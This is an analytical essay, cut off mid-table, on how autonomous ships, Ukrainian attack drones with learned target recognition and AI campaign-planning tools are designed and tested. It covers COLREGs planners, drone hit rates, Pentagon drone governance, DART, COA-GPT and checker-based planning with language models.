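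### Rules written for human sailors

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) date from 1972. They cover three common encounters between power-driven vessels:

- Head-on: both vessels turn to starboard (right), so that each passes on the other's port (left) side.
- Crossing: the vessel with the other on its starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead if it can. The other vessel "stands on", which means holding its course and speed.
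- Overtaking: the overtaking vessel keeps clear, on whichever side it passes.

Sailors need judgement to apply these rules. Rule 8 requires a turn large enough to be "readily apparent" to the other vessel, made in ample time and with regard to good seamanship. Rule 17 requires the stand-on vessel to act if the other vessel waits too long, but doesn't specify the distance at which it must do so. Rule 2 allows a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities for deciding whether a manoeuvre complied.

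Engineers therefore have to supply the numbers. *A Method for Protocol-Based Collision Avoidance between Autonomous Marine Surface Craft* (Benjamin, Leonard and colleagues, 2006) treats an encounter as head-on if the bearing between the vessels is within 15 degrees of the other vessel's heading, and as crossing between 15 and 90 degrees. A tester can read the 15-degree limit in the code but can't check it against the rules, where the limit is given only as "nearly ahead".

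### How MOOS-IvP picks a heading

Benjamin worked at a US Navy research centre and at MIT when he and his colleagues tested the planner now known as MOOS-IvP. It consists of separate modules called behaviours, such as "go to the next waypoint" or "obey the head-on rule". Each behaviour produces an objective function that scores every combination of heading, speed and time on that course. The planner then looks for the combination x with the highest weighted sum:

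maximise w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w_k f_k(x)

Here f₁ to f_k are the behaviours' objective functions, and w₁ to w_k are their weights.

Suppose a boat's waypoint lies ahead and to the left, and another vessel is approaching head-on. The boat keeps a constant speed and can choose from three headings. The waypoint behaviour has a weight of 1.

| Heading | Waypoint score | Head-on score | Total if the head-on weight is 1 | Total if the head-on weight is 2 |
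| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30° left | 100 | 40 | **140** | 180 |
| Straight on | 70 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 30° right | 20 | 100 | 120 | **220** |

The head-on behaviour gives a left turn 40 points because it avoids a collision, even though the boat passes on the wrong side. With equal weights, the boat turns left and breaks Rule 14, the head-on rule. Doubling the head-on weight makes it turn right. The two turns tie at about 153 points when the head-on weight is 4/3, and the boat turns right at any higher weight.

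Adding up whole functions avoids a problem with simpler methods, in which each behaviour outputs only its highest-rated action and the software averages them. If one behaviour outputs a course to the left of an obstacle and another outputs a course to the right, the average is a course straight into it.

The real scores depend on how close the vessels will come. If the other vessel holds its course and speed, the squared distance between the two after t seconds is a quadratic, k₂t² + k₁t + k₀, which is smallest at t = −k₁/2k₂. In one of Benjamin and colleagues' examples, a closest distance below 10 metres counts as a collision and anything above 75 metres scores 100. Between those distances the score rises linearly from 0 to 100, so a pass at 20 metres would score about 15. The head-on behaviour adds a preference for turning right, and the crossing behaviour subtracts points for passing ahead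 of the other vessel.

To search quickly, MOOS-IvP approximates each function with flat-sided pieces, typically about 600 for the waypoint behaviour. It then searches combinations of pieces and discards those that can't beat the best one found so far. This finds the true optimum of the approximated functions, and a 600-megahertz computer could do it four times a second. *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) used the same planner at the same rate on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, in each of several boats guarding a valuable ship.

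Benjamin's team tested the rules on two robotic kayaks that shared their GPS positions by radio. In the head-on test, one kayak turned right to avoid the other, which took no evasive action. In the crossing test, the give-way kayak slowed down instead of turning, because its waypoint function penalised detours but not delays. The team concluded that the method was viable but that their results did not justify calling the system compliant with the COLREGs.

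### Forbidden velocities in CARACaS

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built CARACaS, an autonomy system that has controlled several uncrewed boats. *Safe Maritime Navigation with COLREGS Using Velocity Obstacles*, by Kuwata, Wolf and colleagues, describes how it applies the collision rules. For each nearby vessel, the planner calculates every velocity (a speed and a heading) that would eventually cause a collision if neither vessel changed course. It rules out these velocities, which, when plotted, form a cone called a velocity obstacle.

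When the boat is overtaking another vessel, meeting one head-on or giving way to one from the right, the planner also rules out velocities that would pass with the other vessel on the boat's right. It then scores the remaining velocities in a grid of 4,096. A velocity scores worse if it has a short time to collision or differs from the velocity that leads to the goal. The time to collision also affects the scores of velocities in a buffer around the cone. Each search takes about a millisecond, and the boat repeats it once a second.

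In the worked example, CARACaS would rule out the left turn before scoring it, however heavily the waypoint was weighted. MOOS-IvP weighs a rule against other aims, whereas CARACaS mostly treats it as a limit. A limit is easier to test, but it can leave no permitted option when several vessels are close together. The engineers also still have to decide when the limit applies. In one test on the water, the boat turned left in front of an oncoming vessel because its goal was in that direction and the vessel was still far off.

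Other results also depended on engineering choices that the COLREGs don't settle. The boat didn't apply the rules to very slow vessels because it couldn't estimate their headings reliably. The planner kept applying a rule for a set number of steps after its conditions ended, so that noisy sensor readings wouldn't make the boat weave and confuse other drivers. When a vessel crossing from the left failed to give way, the boat made an emergency manoeuvre, because the velocity obstacle applies whether or not the other vessel obeys the rules.

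### From Sea Hunter to Defiant

In 2010 DARPA began ACTUV, a programme to develop an uncrewed ship that could follow submarines for long periods. Leidos, the main contractor, reused code from CARACaS and from DARPA's driverless-car competitions to reduce the project's risk. NREC, a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, built the path planner. The planner used charts, sensor data and mission objectives to search for the best safe course, and it had to follow operational rules that a local captain could change.

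Leidos's chief autonomy scientist said the ship had to avoid collisions and also manoeuvre as a crewed vessel would, so that it didn't alarm others nearby (Touchton, 2016, in *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea*). That is a reason to write the collision rules into the planner, though a learned policy trained on the tracks of real ships might also behave in a familiar way.

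Leidos assessed compliance with the collision rules in about 26,000 simulated runs of more than 750 encounters, which former naval officers helped to design. It then put the software on a workboat. Cargo Business News (2014) reports 42 days of tests at sea and 101 scenarios, in which the boat stayed more than a kilometre from the other vessel. If all 101 succeeded and were representative, the chance of failure is below about 3% per encounter, at 95% confidence. But the sea tests involved only one interfering vessel at a time, and keeping that distance doesn't show that the boat passed on the correct side.

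The simulated runs are useful only if the simulator resembles the sea, the scenarios cover real encounters and the scoring agrees with experienced mariners. Leidos identified all three conditions itself. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues worked on the scoring in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, where they developed numerical measures of compliance.

The resulting ship, Sea Hunter, entered the water in 2016. The Pentagon's Overlord programme then converted larger vessels. One of them, Ranger, travelled more than 4,700 nautical miles in 2020, "almost entirely" autonomously (Lopez, 2021, *DOD's Autonomous Vessel Sails Through Transit Test, Participates in Exercise Dawn Blitz*). The U.S. Navy's *Ghost Fleet Overlord Unmanned Surface Vessel Program Completes Second Autonomous Transit* (2021) reports that a second vessel, Nomad, travelled 4,421 miles, 98% of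 them autonomously. People steered both vessels through the Panama Canal. The canal is about 44 nautical miles long, so it could account for half of the 2% that Nomad did not travel autonomously. By the time the Navy took over the two vessels, they had covered 28,982 miles autonomously.

DARPA's No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme built Defiant, a 180-foot ship with no space for a crew. Its designers aimed for 90% reliability during a year at sea. In September 2025, Defiant sailed 1,100 nautical miles down the Pacific coast in five days, and it later covered another 1,000. Engineers spent the winter making it more reliable, and in March 2026 it was in acceptance trials for improved navigation and machinery software, according to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*. MarineLink's *Arc to Supply Power Management, Electrical Systems for USV Defiant* (2026) now gives its endurance as up to 90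 days. Keeping the machinery running may be harder than choosing a course, because nobody is on board to repair an engine.

Long voyages test a vessel's machinery well but test how it follows the collision rules much less, because ships meet few others in the open ocean. Leidos (2026) reports 14,000 hours of "safe autonomous operation" across its vessels and software. If a vessel had a risky encounter once every 100 hours, that would be 140 encounters. Even if all of them went safely, they would show only that fewer than about 2% go wrong, and that estimate treats a decade of different vessels and software versions as one system.

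### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

The Navy's small drone boats had two publicly reported accidents in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing one of the drones out of a Californian harbour when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. The captain declined medical attention. The Navy preliminarily found that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but officials didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it (DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

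In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second one hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers, without publicly giving a reason.

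Neither account lists a planner's choice of course or a learned policy as a cause. It is unclear why the second boat in July didn't avoid the stalled one, since avoiding a stalled boat is a basic task for collision avoidance software. The communication failures show a drawback of the modular designs that testers favour, because the interface between two suppliers' software can fail even if each part works alone.

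The Navy kept expanding its uncrewed fleet despite the accidents. Its force of small drone boats grew from four to hundreds during 2025, according to Military Times' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026). In April 2026 the Navy moved Sea Hunter's sister ship, Seahawk, from experimental use to the operational fleet. By September Seahawk was sailing with a carrier strike group, and Sea Hunter had covered more than 2,000 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego.

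For its next medium-sized ships, the Navy has skipped government-funded prototypes and chosen seven companies to demonstrate vessels at sea. It will pay $15 million to each company that succeeds. The tests were due to end by October 2026 but are now scheduled to finish in December (The Maritime Executive's *Prototype Warfare* (2026)). The vessels must at least comply with the COLREGs, as TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* reports. The Navy also plans to retest the autonomy software after connecting it to the controls of the production boats, which should help catch the kind of interface fault reported in 2025.

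The ships must also be able to find other vessels without emitting radio signals, and so without radar. They will probably depend on cameras then, and software usually needs a trained network to recognise ships in images. The Navy's requirements could therefore increase the use of learned perception while leaving a planner to choose the course.

### Learning the rules by trial and error

Researchers have also trained policies to avoid collisions at sea. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* used a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The network processes recent and current observations and can handle any number of nearby ships. The reward function includes terms for following the COLREGs.

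The researchers tested the policy in simulation on encounters with a single ship from different directions, then on 18 standard scenarios with several ships. They compared it with a velocity-obstacle planner and another explicit method, and judged the policy promising. Success in all 18 scenarios would be very limited evidence of reliability, because the failure rate could still be as high as 15% even if the scenarios were a random sample of real encounters.

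Reward designers and planner designers both have to turn "readily apparent" into a number. But if a captain later wants to suspend one rule, engineers can switch off the corresponding part of a planner. MIT's newer version of MOOS-IvP allows this for boats in formation, which may need to suspend the stand-on rule while still obeying the head-on rule. A learned policy would need retraining, unless its designers had made each rule an input and trained the policy on every useful combination of active rules.

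Some simulation tests of explicit planners have also covered few cases. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17* (2019) describes a planner with three layers of optimisation, which handle the long-range route, encounters with other vessels and emergencies. The planner avoided collisions in all three scenarios, including with vessels that ignored the rules. Three scenarios are too few to establish reliability, but testers can at least inspect how the planner represents each rule.

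### The law of the sea or military approval

The developers' stated reasons for their choices mostly concern the COLREGs. Benjamin and colleagues argued that, until the law was adapted to robotic vessels, a prudent operator would make them follow the existing rules. They added up objective functions because sailors often have to satisfy several flexible rules at once. Kuwata and colleagues chose velocity obstacles because these show which side a boat will pass on, and because earlier methods, including neural networks, scaled badly to several boats and rules. Neither team cited military certification.

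The written rules don't fully explain the choice of explicit planners. Both planners predate the main successes of deep reinforcement learning, so their designers weren't rejecting today's learned policies. Leidos then reused existing code, which carried an older design into ACTUV, as the legacy explanation predicts. The rules also favour explicit software of any kind, since if-then instructions could encode them too. Search has an advantage when several rules apply at once and many possible manoeuvres satisfy them to different degrees.

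The Navy won't buy a medium-sized uncrewed ship that can't comply with the collision rules, so military approval currently requires compliance. That could change if the Navy relaxed its own standards. Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* that uncrewed ships can take on a higher "Acceptable Level of Risk" than crewed ones. The Navy can accept that risk for its own ship, but not for the crew of a fishing boat crossing its path, so developers would still have a reason to write the rules into a planner for shared waters even if military testers stopped asking for it.

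## Cheap attack drones with learned target recognition

Russia and Ukraine both use small attack drones that cost hundreds of dollars and fly into their targets. A pilot steers most of them using video from the drone's camera, so they are called first-person-view (FPV) drones. Russia made about two million in 2025 and Ukraine closer to three million, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. A growing number use a trained network to recognise or track the target, and finish the attack without the pilot.

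A drone this cheap can be worth buying even if it often fails. If other aircraft avoided learned policies because of the risk of losing the vehicle, we would expect these drones to use them freely.

### What the network does

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that costs about $50 to $100. The pilot finds a truck in the video and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps refining the truck's outline. On Helsing's HX-2, a more expensive drone, the software can also find the target. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian commander said that the pilot confirms the software's choice and the drone then continues alone.

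Conventional code handles much of the work other than target recognition. ZIR, another Ukrainian company, combines a trained recogniser with ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. In the final approach, the software only has to keep the drone on course towards a target that someone has already chosen, so it needs neither an explicit planner nor a learned policy.

Some reconnaissance drones in Ukraine have a similar division between learned and traditional methods. The US manufacturer Skydio uses deep learning to detect vehicles, but improved its navigation without GPS partly with traditional geometric methods. Shield AI's V-BAT uses explicit optimisation to find the position, heading and speed that best fit all its sensor readings, but not to choose what to do. For long-range attack drones, people do most of the planning before take-off. A route may have more than 1,000 waypoints, and one operator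 described a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission.

### Why learning started with recognition

Engineers can write rules for steering, but not for what a vehicle looks like. Older recognition software offered an explicit alternative to learned recognition by comparing sensor readings with stored templates. This method works poorly when a truck is half hidden or seen from an unusual direction. According to CSIS, AI performs better and costs less.

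Target recognition also suits cheap hardware. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that machine learning is easier to add to drones when a model performs a specific, predictable task that needs little memory or processing power. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, so they can run the models on inexpensive chips and retrain them quickly.

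Jamming made the need for onboard target recognition urgent. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that enemy jamming brought down 31% of a Ukrainian drone team's sorties during his six months on the team. Pilots also lose the signal near the ground, when hills or buildings block it. According to CSIS, the portable jammers that protect valuable targets reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, so the software only has to guide it without the pilot for a short time. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot said of a strike 20 kilometres away, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

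Armies can also defeat jamming without machine learning, by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable. But Jajcay reports that ten kilometres of cable roughly doubles the drone's price, and that the cable can snag on obstacles. A cable also doesn't reduce the need for skilled pilots. The basic Ukrainian pilot course takes about five weeks, whereas CSIS found that soldiers learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

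Developers gave CSIS three reasons: jamming, cost and the shortage of skilled pilots. Ukraine has a formal process for taking these modules into service, but has deliberately sped it up. Developers still ended up with learned perception and conventional control, as Boeing did with TaxiNet. This is evidence against the strong hypothesis, because the division appeared without much pressure from certification. A simpler explanation is that developers use learning where they can't write the rule, and steering towards a tracked object is an old problem with good conventional solutions.

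### How often the drones hit

| Drone | Reported success | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FPV, manual | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | Interviews with front-line pilots |
| FPV, manual, one team | 43% of sorties, or 20–30% counting missions the team declined | Jajcay's own records |
| Drones with autonomous guidance | 70–80%, up from 10–20% | Interviews with military organisations and companies |
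| Helsing HF-1 | More than 50% near Pokrovsk | A sergeant in the unit |
| Helsing HX-2, front line | 5 of 14, or 36% | A Ukrainian document |
| Helsing HX-2, trials | Close to 100% | Helsing |

None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, in which the same pilots attack similar targets under similar jamming with and without assistance. The most striking one, the rise to 70–80%, comes from CSIS, whose interviewees in several organisations agreed on it, though some of them worked for drone companies. In July 2024, before most of these drones had flown, a Ukrainian official predicted that AI would bring hit rates of around 80%, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

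Jajcay's records allow a rough check of the 70–80% figure. Of every 100 sorties, 43 succeeded, and in about 10 the drone hit the target but the warhead didn't detonate. Jamming and interference stopped at least 37. Better guidance would not have prevented the warhead failures, so reaching 70–80% would have meant turning 27 to 37 of the other 47 failures into successes. This was possible only if the guidance overcame most of the jamming.

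The success rate also depends on where counting starts. Suppose a unit prepares 100 drones and 25 have faults, which is close to Jajcay's experience. Jamming stops 23 of the remaining 75 before the software locks on, and 47 of the last 52 hit. The success rate is 90% from lock-on, 63% from take-off and 47% from preparation. A company could truthfully advertise a 90% success rate even though only 47% of the drones the unit prepared hit their targets.

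The HX-2 has the widest gap between its maker's figures and the army's. Militarnyi's *WELT: German HX-2 Drones in Ukraine Prove Only 35% Accurate* reports 5 hits in 14 attempts, citing the German newspaper's report on a document that Ukraine sent to Germany's defence ministry. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 65%, which includes Jajcay's 43% for manual drones but excludes anything near 100%. The reported causes included unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

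However, these results may reveal little about learned guidance. According to a German ministry presentation from November 2025, described by Kyiv Post citing Bloomberg, only 25% of HX-2s could launch in front-line tests. The presentation also stated that Helsing's drones lacked the components needed for all three of their planned AI functions, including terminal guidance. It is unclear whether the drones used in the 14 attempts also lacked these components.

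Helsing disputes the criticism. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* quotes the company as claiming hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Helsing also points to a Ukrainian unit that asked for more than 1,000 additional drones after testing the HX-2. But Helsing told DW that too few had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment, and didn't answer a question about the current hit rate. On the mission DW watched, the motor failed to start at first, and the crew later aborted because of cloud. The crew hit a truck on its next deployment.

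### When recognition fails

The HX-2 can't distinguish a destroyed target from an intact one, according to the commander DW interviewed, so without a careful pilot it could attack a wreck. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS lists these decoys among the main difficulties for recognition software, but also says the software spots decoys that fool people. Both claims may be true of different decoys, and CSIS gives no error rates. Fog, snow, darkness and dense towns also make recognition harder.

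A correct label can still lead to a wrong attack, because recognising a van doesn't establish who is inside. ZIR's recogniser can identify infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, among other things. Soldiers also use vans, and Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) shows a drone about to strike a Russian one.

The operator is supposed to catch such errors when confirming the target. Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, quotes praise for software that marks a target a kilometre away, when the operator may not even see it. An operator who confirms a target at that distance may be trusting the software more than checking it.

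Once the drone has locked on, the pilot may be unable to call off the attack. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, summarising a New York Times report, describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Ukranian Drones* describes an attack in which a Bumblebee lost its signal on the way down and continued into the wall of a building. If a civilian had walked up to the building in those last seconds, the crew could not have stopped the drone.

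### Faster fielding in the United States

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, announced in 2023, also aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has since replaced it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the group started in late 2025 with $225 million and that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion. It is unclear what testing Replicator's drones had to pass before delivery.

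In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, to buy and train with low-cost American drones, and in July Hegseth committed it to arming combat units with them. The department's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) summarises what these orders say about production, supply and training. It doesn't give their testing terms, so it doesn't show whether the orders relaxed any testing requirements.

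That memorandum, signed on 29 June 2026, put most smaller drones, uncrewed vessels, ground robots and autonomy software under one portfolio manager. Existing major programmes and the Navy's medium-sized ships are excluded. The manager approves programmes, sets their safety certification standards, oversees operational testing and decides when a system is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

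The memorandum gives the manager the power to revise safety certification standards, though it doesn't waive any test or set a maximum failure rate. It also tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". The official responsible for delivering drones quickly will therefore also judge whether they are ready. One office that sees every programme's test results could stop a bad drone sooner than several competing offices could, but it also has more reason to accept weak evidence. The board that advises the manager has seats for the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, two under secretaries and the service secretaries, but no guaranteed seat for the director of operational testing.

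Some requirements could still make the testing stricter. The manager must report operational test results to the deputy secretary every quarter and, within 120 days of appointment, must plan criteria for entering production. Those criteria will matter more than the memorandum's general language because they could specify how often a recogniser may pick the wrong target.

Hegseth proposed the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the services' separate drone efforts under one headquarters. The command needs legislation, but the project's leaders wrote that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress did not act. Vincent lists deadlines for guidance to the forces, career fields, talks with Congress and the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027, but none for testing. The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed forces,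 so the command will probably favour designs it can update quickly.

### Combat as a test

Supporters of early fielding can point to formal requirements that were out of date. Skydio designed its older X2 drone around US military requirements from the early 2010s, and it struggled against Russian jamming. The X2 may well have passed verification against those requirements, but it failed validation in Ukraine. Helsing also learned from combat what to fix. Its HF-1 did badly at first, according to the sergeant who later gave its hit rate as more than 50%, and improved after the company acted on soldiers' complaints.

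*Defining Autonomy* argues that Russia learns from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It proposes that the US military experiment now, but on its own training grounds, and systematically analyze after each mission how the software behaves and where it fails.

Combat gives a good measure of how often a drone hits, because hits and misses are common, but a poor measure of rare mistakes. Suppose one strike in 1,000 kills civilians or friendly troops because of a recognition error. A unit that makes 100 strikes has about a 90% chance of seeing no such error, yet 100,000 strikes would produce about 100 of them. Ruling out a rate that high would take, by the 3/n bound, about 3,000 strikes without such an error, all with the same version of the network, and a reliable record of who was hit.

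Reliable records are hard to get. A second drone filmed the Bumblebee's attack, but it was still unclear whether anyone in the building was harmed. When civilians die, investigators have to separate recognition errors from pilots' mistakes and deliberate attacks. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian FPV drones hit clearly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari". Total civilian casualties therefore can't show how often recognition fails.

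Jajcay describes Ukrainian soldiers who switch on portable jammers whenever they hear a drone, without waiting to learn whose it is. This wastes friendly drones, but it also gives the soldiers some protection if a friendly pilot mistakes them for the enemy. They lose that protection if the drone can finish its attack despite jamming.

Testers can stage situations that rarely arise in combat. They could fly an unarmed drone towards thousands of civilian vans, wrecks and friendly vehicles, and count how often the software marks them as targets. Video from Ukraine could help them choose more realistic cases. These tests wouldn't reproduce every trick an enemy might try, but the testers would know what each object actually was.

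These drones still depend heavily on the person who confirms the target. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will end human targeting completely. Kakissis (2026) reports, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. If pilots stop confirming targets, armies will lose a check on recognition errors and one of the few people who can report them.

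## Campaign planning software, from DART to language models

Headquarters staff use software to plan how forces will move, what they will attack and in what order. This software doesn't steer a vehicle, so it needs no airworthiness approval, and staff can change a bad plan before anyone acts on it. In the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, American logistics staff checked deployment plans with an explicit planning tool called DART. Staff now also use large language models, neural networks trained on text, which can write a plan themselves.

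### Checking a deployment with DART

DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, came out of a DARPA research programme. Developers built the first operational version in autumn 1990 for US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves American troops and cargo around the world. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) explains that DART stored a plan as a list of movement requirements. Each gave a unit or cargo, its route through two ports, and dates such as the latest acceptable arrival. A medium-sized plan had about 7,000 requirements and a large one had 40,000.

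Planners then entered the available ships and aircraft, the ports, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. A simulator called RAPIDSIM tried to schedule every delivery, taking the requirements in order of priority, mainly by latest arrival date, and assigning each to whichever suitable ship or aircraft would arrive soonest.

This rule is fast but can miss a better plan. Suppose a fast ship takes 10 days, a slow one takes 16, and each can make one trip. Either of two cargoes would fill a ship:

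| Assignment | Cargo A: ready day 0, due day 18 | Cargo B: ready day 6, due day 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAPIDSIM's rule: A takes the fast ship | Arrives day 10 | Arrives day 22, three days late |
| Swapped: B takes the fast ship | Arrives day 16 | Arrives day 16 |

A late delivery in the results therefore didn't prove that the deployment was impossible. A human planner had to notice the problem, change the plan and run the simulator again. DART had a written model, but people did most of the searching, so it was closer to a plan checker than to a full explicit planner. By the end of 1992, its developers had not integrated the part meant to generate plans, although in a January 1992 demonstration the research institute SRI International had connected DART to a separate planner that could generate them.

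DART's main advantage was speed. According to Berliner and colleagues, planners had often waited days between running a simulation and acting on its results, and DART cut the wait to minutes. Its results still depended on the data. If a record had no port, RAPIDSIM could fill in a default, so an incomplete plan might look workable unless someone read the list of warnings.

### Six days from specification to test report

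Transcom's specification for DART is dated 10 November 1990, and the contractor's first test report is dated 16 November. Four more test reports and a supplement had appeared by May 1992, and there were 12 progress reviews in 1991. Berliner and colleagues list no risk analysis studies. They argue that only planners doing their real jobs could determine whether DART met its goal, so its acceptance relied heavily on validation by users.

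DART's developers wanted to replace slow, awkward systems and avoid the long delays of military software purchasing. They didn't cite certification as a reason for the explicit design, and in 1990 they had no learned system that could have done the job. DART is therefore weak evidence that assurance requirements lead militaries to choose explicit software.

Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites a US Commerce Department report for the well-known claim that DART's use in the Gulf repaid 30 years of government investment in AI research, but he gives no calculation. DART also shouldn't get credit for the whole deployment, because a different system, ADANS, helped schedule an airlift averaging more than 100 missions a day (*Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*).

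### Plans written by language models

A course of action, or COA, is one candidate plan for a mission. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the Army Research Laboratory, used GPT-4 to write such plans in seconds. GPT-4 received the objective, a description of the terrain, excerpts from military doctrine and the position of every unit. Each plan assigned each friendly unit one command, such as attacking a specific enemy unit. A person could ask for changes before approving the plan, and a modified version of the video game StarCraft II then simulated the battle.

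In the test scenario, 16 friendly units had to cross a river and defeat 17 hostile ones. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each retreat and each friendly unit lost. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4% below a human expert on average. It also beat policies trained by reinforcement learning, the best of which needed 112,000 simulated battles.

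However, COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because its units kept their opening orders, while the human and the learned policies could issue new commands throughout the battle. The scoring also did little to discourage losses. A plan that destroyed four more enemy units but lost three more of its own would score 10 points higher, even though a commander might not consider it better.

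GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are out of date. The Pentagon has since moved on to larger projects such as Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that Scale AI won the prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril supplying its Lattice software and Microsoft its language models. The first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) lists campaign development and allocating resources across a theatre among Thunderforge's purposes.

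Thunderforge uses several AI agents to criticise a war plan from different military perspectives. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, the project is also meant to connect the agents to established military simulations. That would make it a hybrid, in which learned systems propose and criticise plans and explicit models simulate the results.

*Media Monitor* (2026) attributes the 36% figure advertised in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", which found output at least as good as that of control groups. Neither source names the tester or gives the number of teams, and faster analysis doesn't show that the resulting campaign would work.

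### A checker that counts fuel

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a general way to combine the two kinds of software. A language model drafts a plan, and separate programs, rather than the model itself, check it against requirements such as timing and resources. The programs send error messages back to the model, which tries again until a draft passes or the attempts run out.

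Suppose a model plans for 20 trucks to carry ammunition 300 kilometres from a port to a base and then drive back. Each truck starts with 400 litres of fuel and burns 0.8 litres per kilometre. The base can spare 2,000 litres. After each leg, the checker calculates

fuel left = fuel at the start + fuel added − 0.8 × distance

and rejects the plan if any truck falls below the required minimum, which is initially zero.

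| Draft | Left on reaching the base | Added per truck | Left on returning | Total taken from the base | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. 20 trucks, no refuelling | 160 L | 0 L | −80 L | 0 L | Rejected: 80 L short per truck |
| 2. 20 trucks refuel | 160 L | 80 L | 0 L | 1,600 L | Passes |
| 3. 20 trucks, 40 L reserve | 160 L | 120 L | 40 L | 2,400 L | Rejected: the base has too little fuel |
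| 4. 16 trucks, 40 L reserve | 160 L | 120 L | 40 L | 1,920 L | Passes |

The second draft passes because no rule requires a reserve, even though a short detour would strand the convoy. An officer notices this and adds the rule, which leads to the third and fourth drafts. The final plan delivers a fifth less ammunition, and the commander has to decide whether that is enough.

Like the monitors around vehicles, the checker enforces only limits that someone has written down. Its job is easier in one respect, because a rejected plan stays a draft and requires no backup manoeuvre.

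The design is weaker if the language model also writes the rules. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models turn ordinary language into formal planning problems, and a planner tests whether the results can be executed. A description that leaves out fuel could still pass this test, and a checker using that description would approve the first draft.

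Johns Hopkins APL is applying a similar combination to wargames by adding language models to an established military simulation framework, as described in CSIAC's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis*. The simulation is meant to rule out impossible moves, such as landing 16 aircraft on the moon, an example from a remark quoted by Breaking Defense (2025).

### How well current models plan

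Early language models were poor planners, but Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) that this has changed. They created 360 new tasks in eight areas and used a separate program to check every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, solved more than Scorpion Maidu, the strongest explicit planner in the comparison.

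| Tasks | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport (45) | 33 | 27 | 30 |
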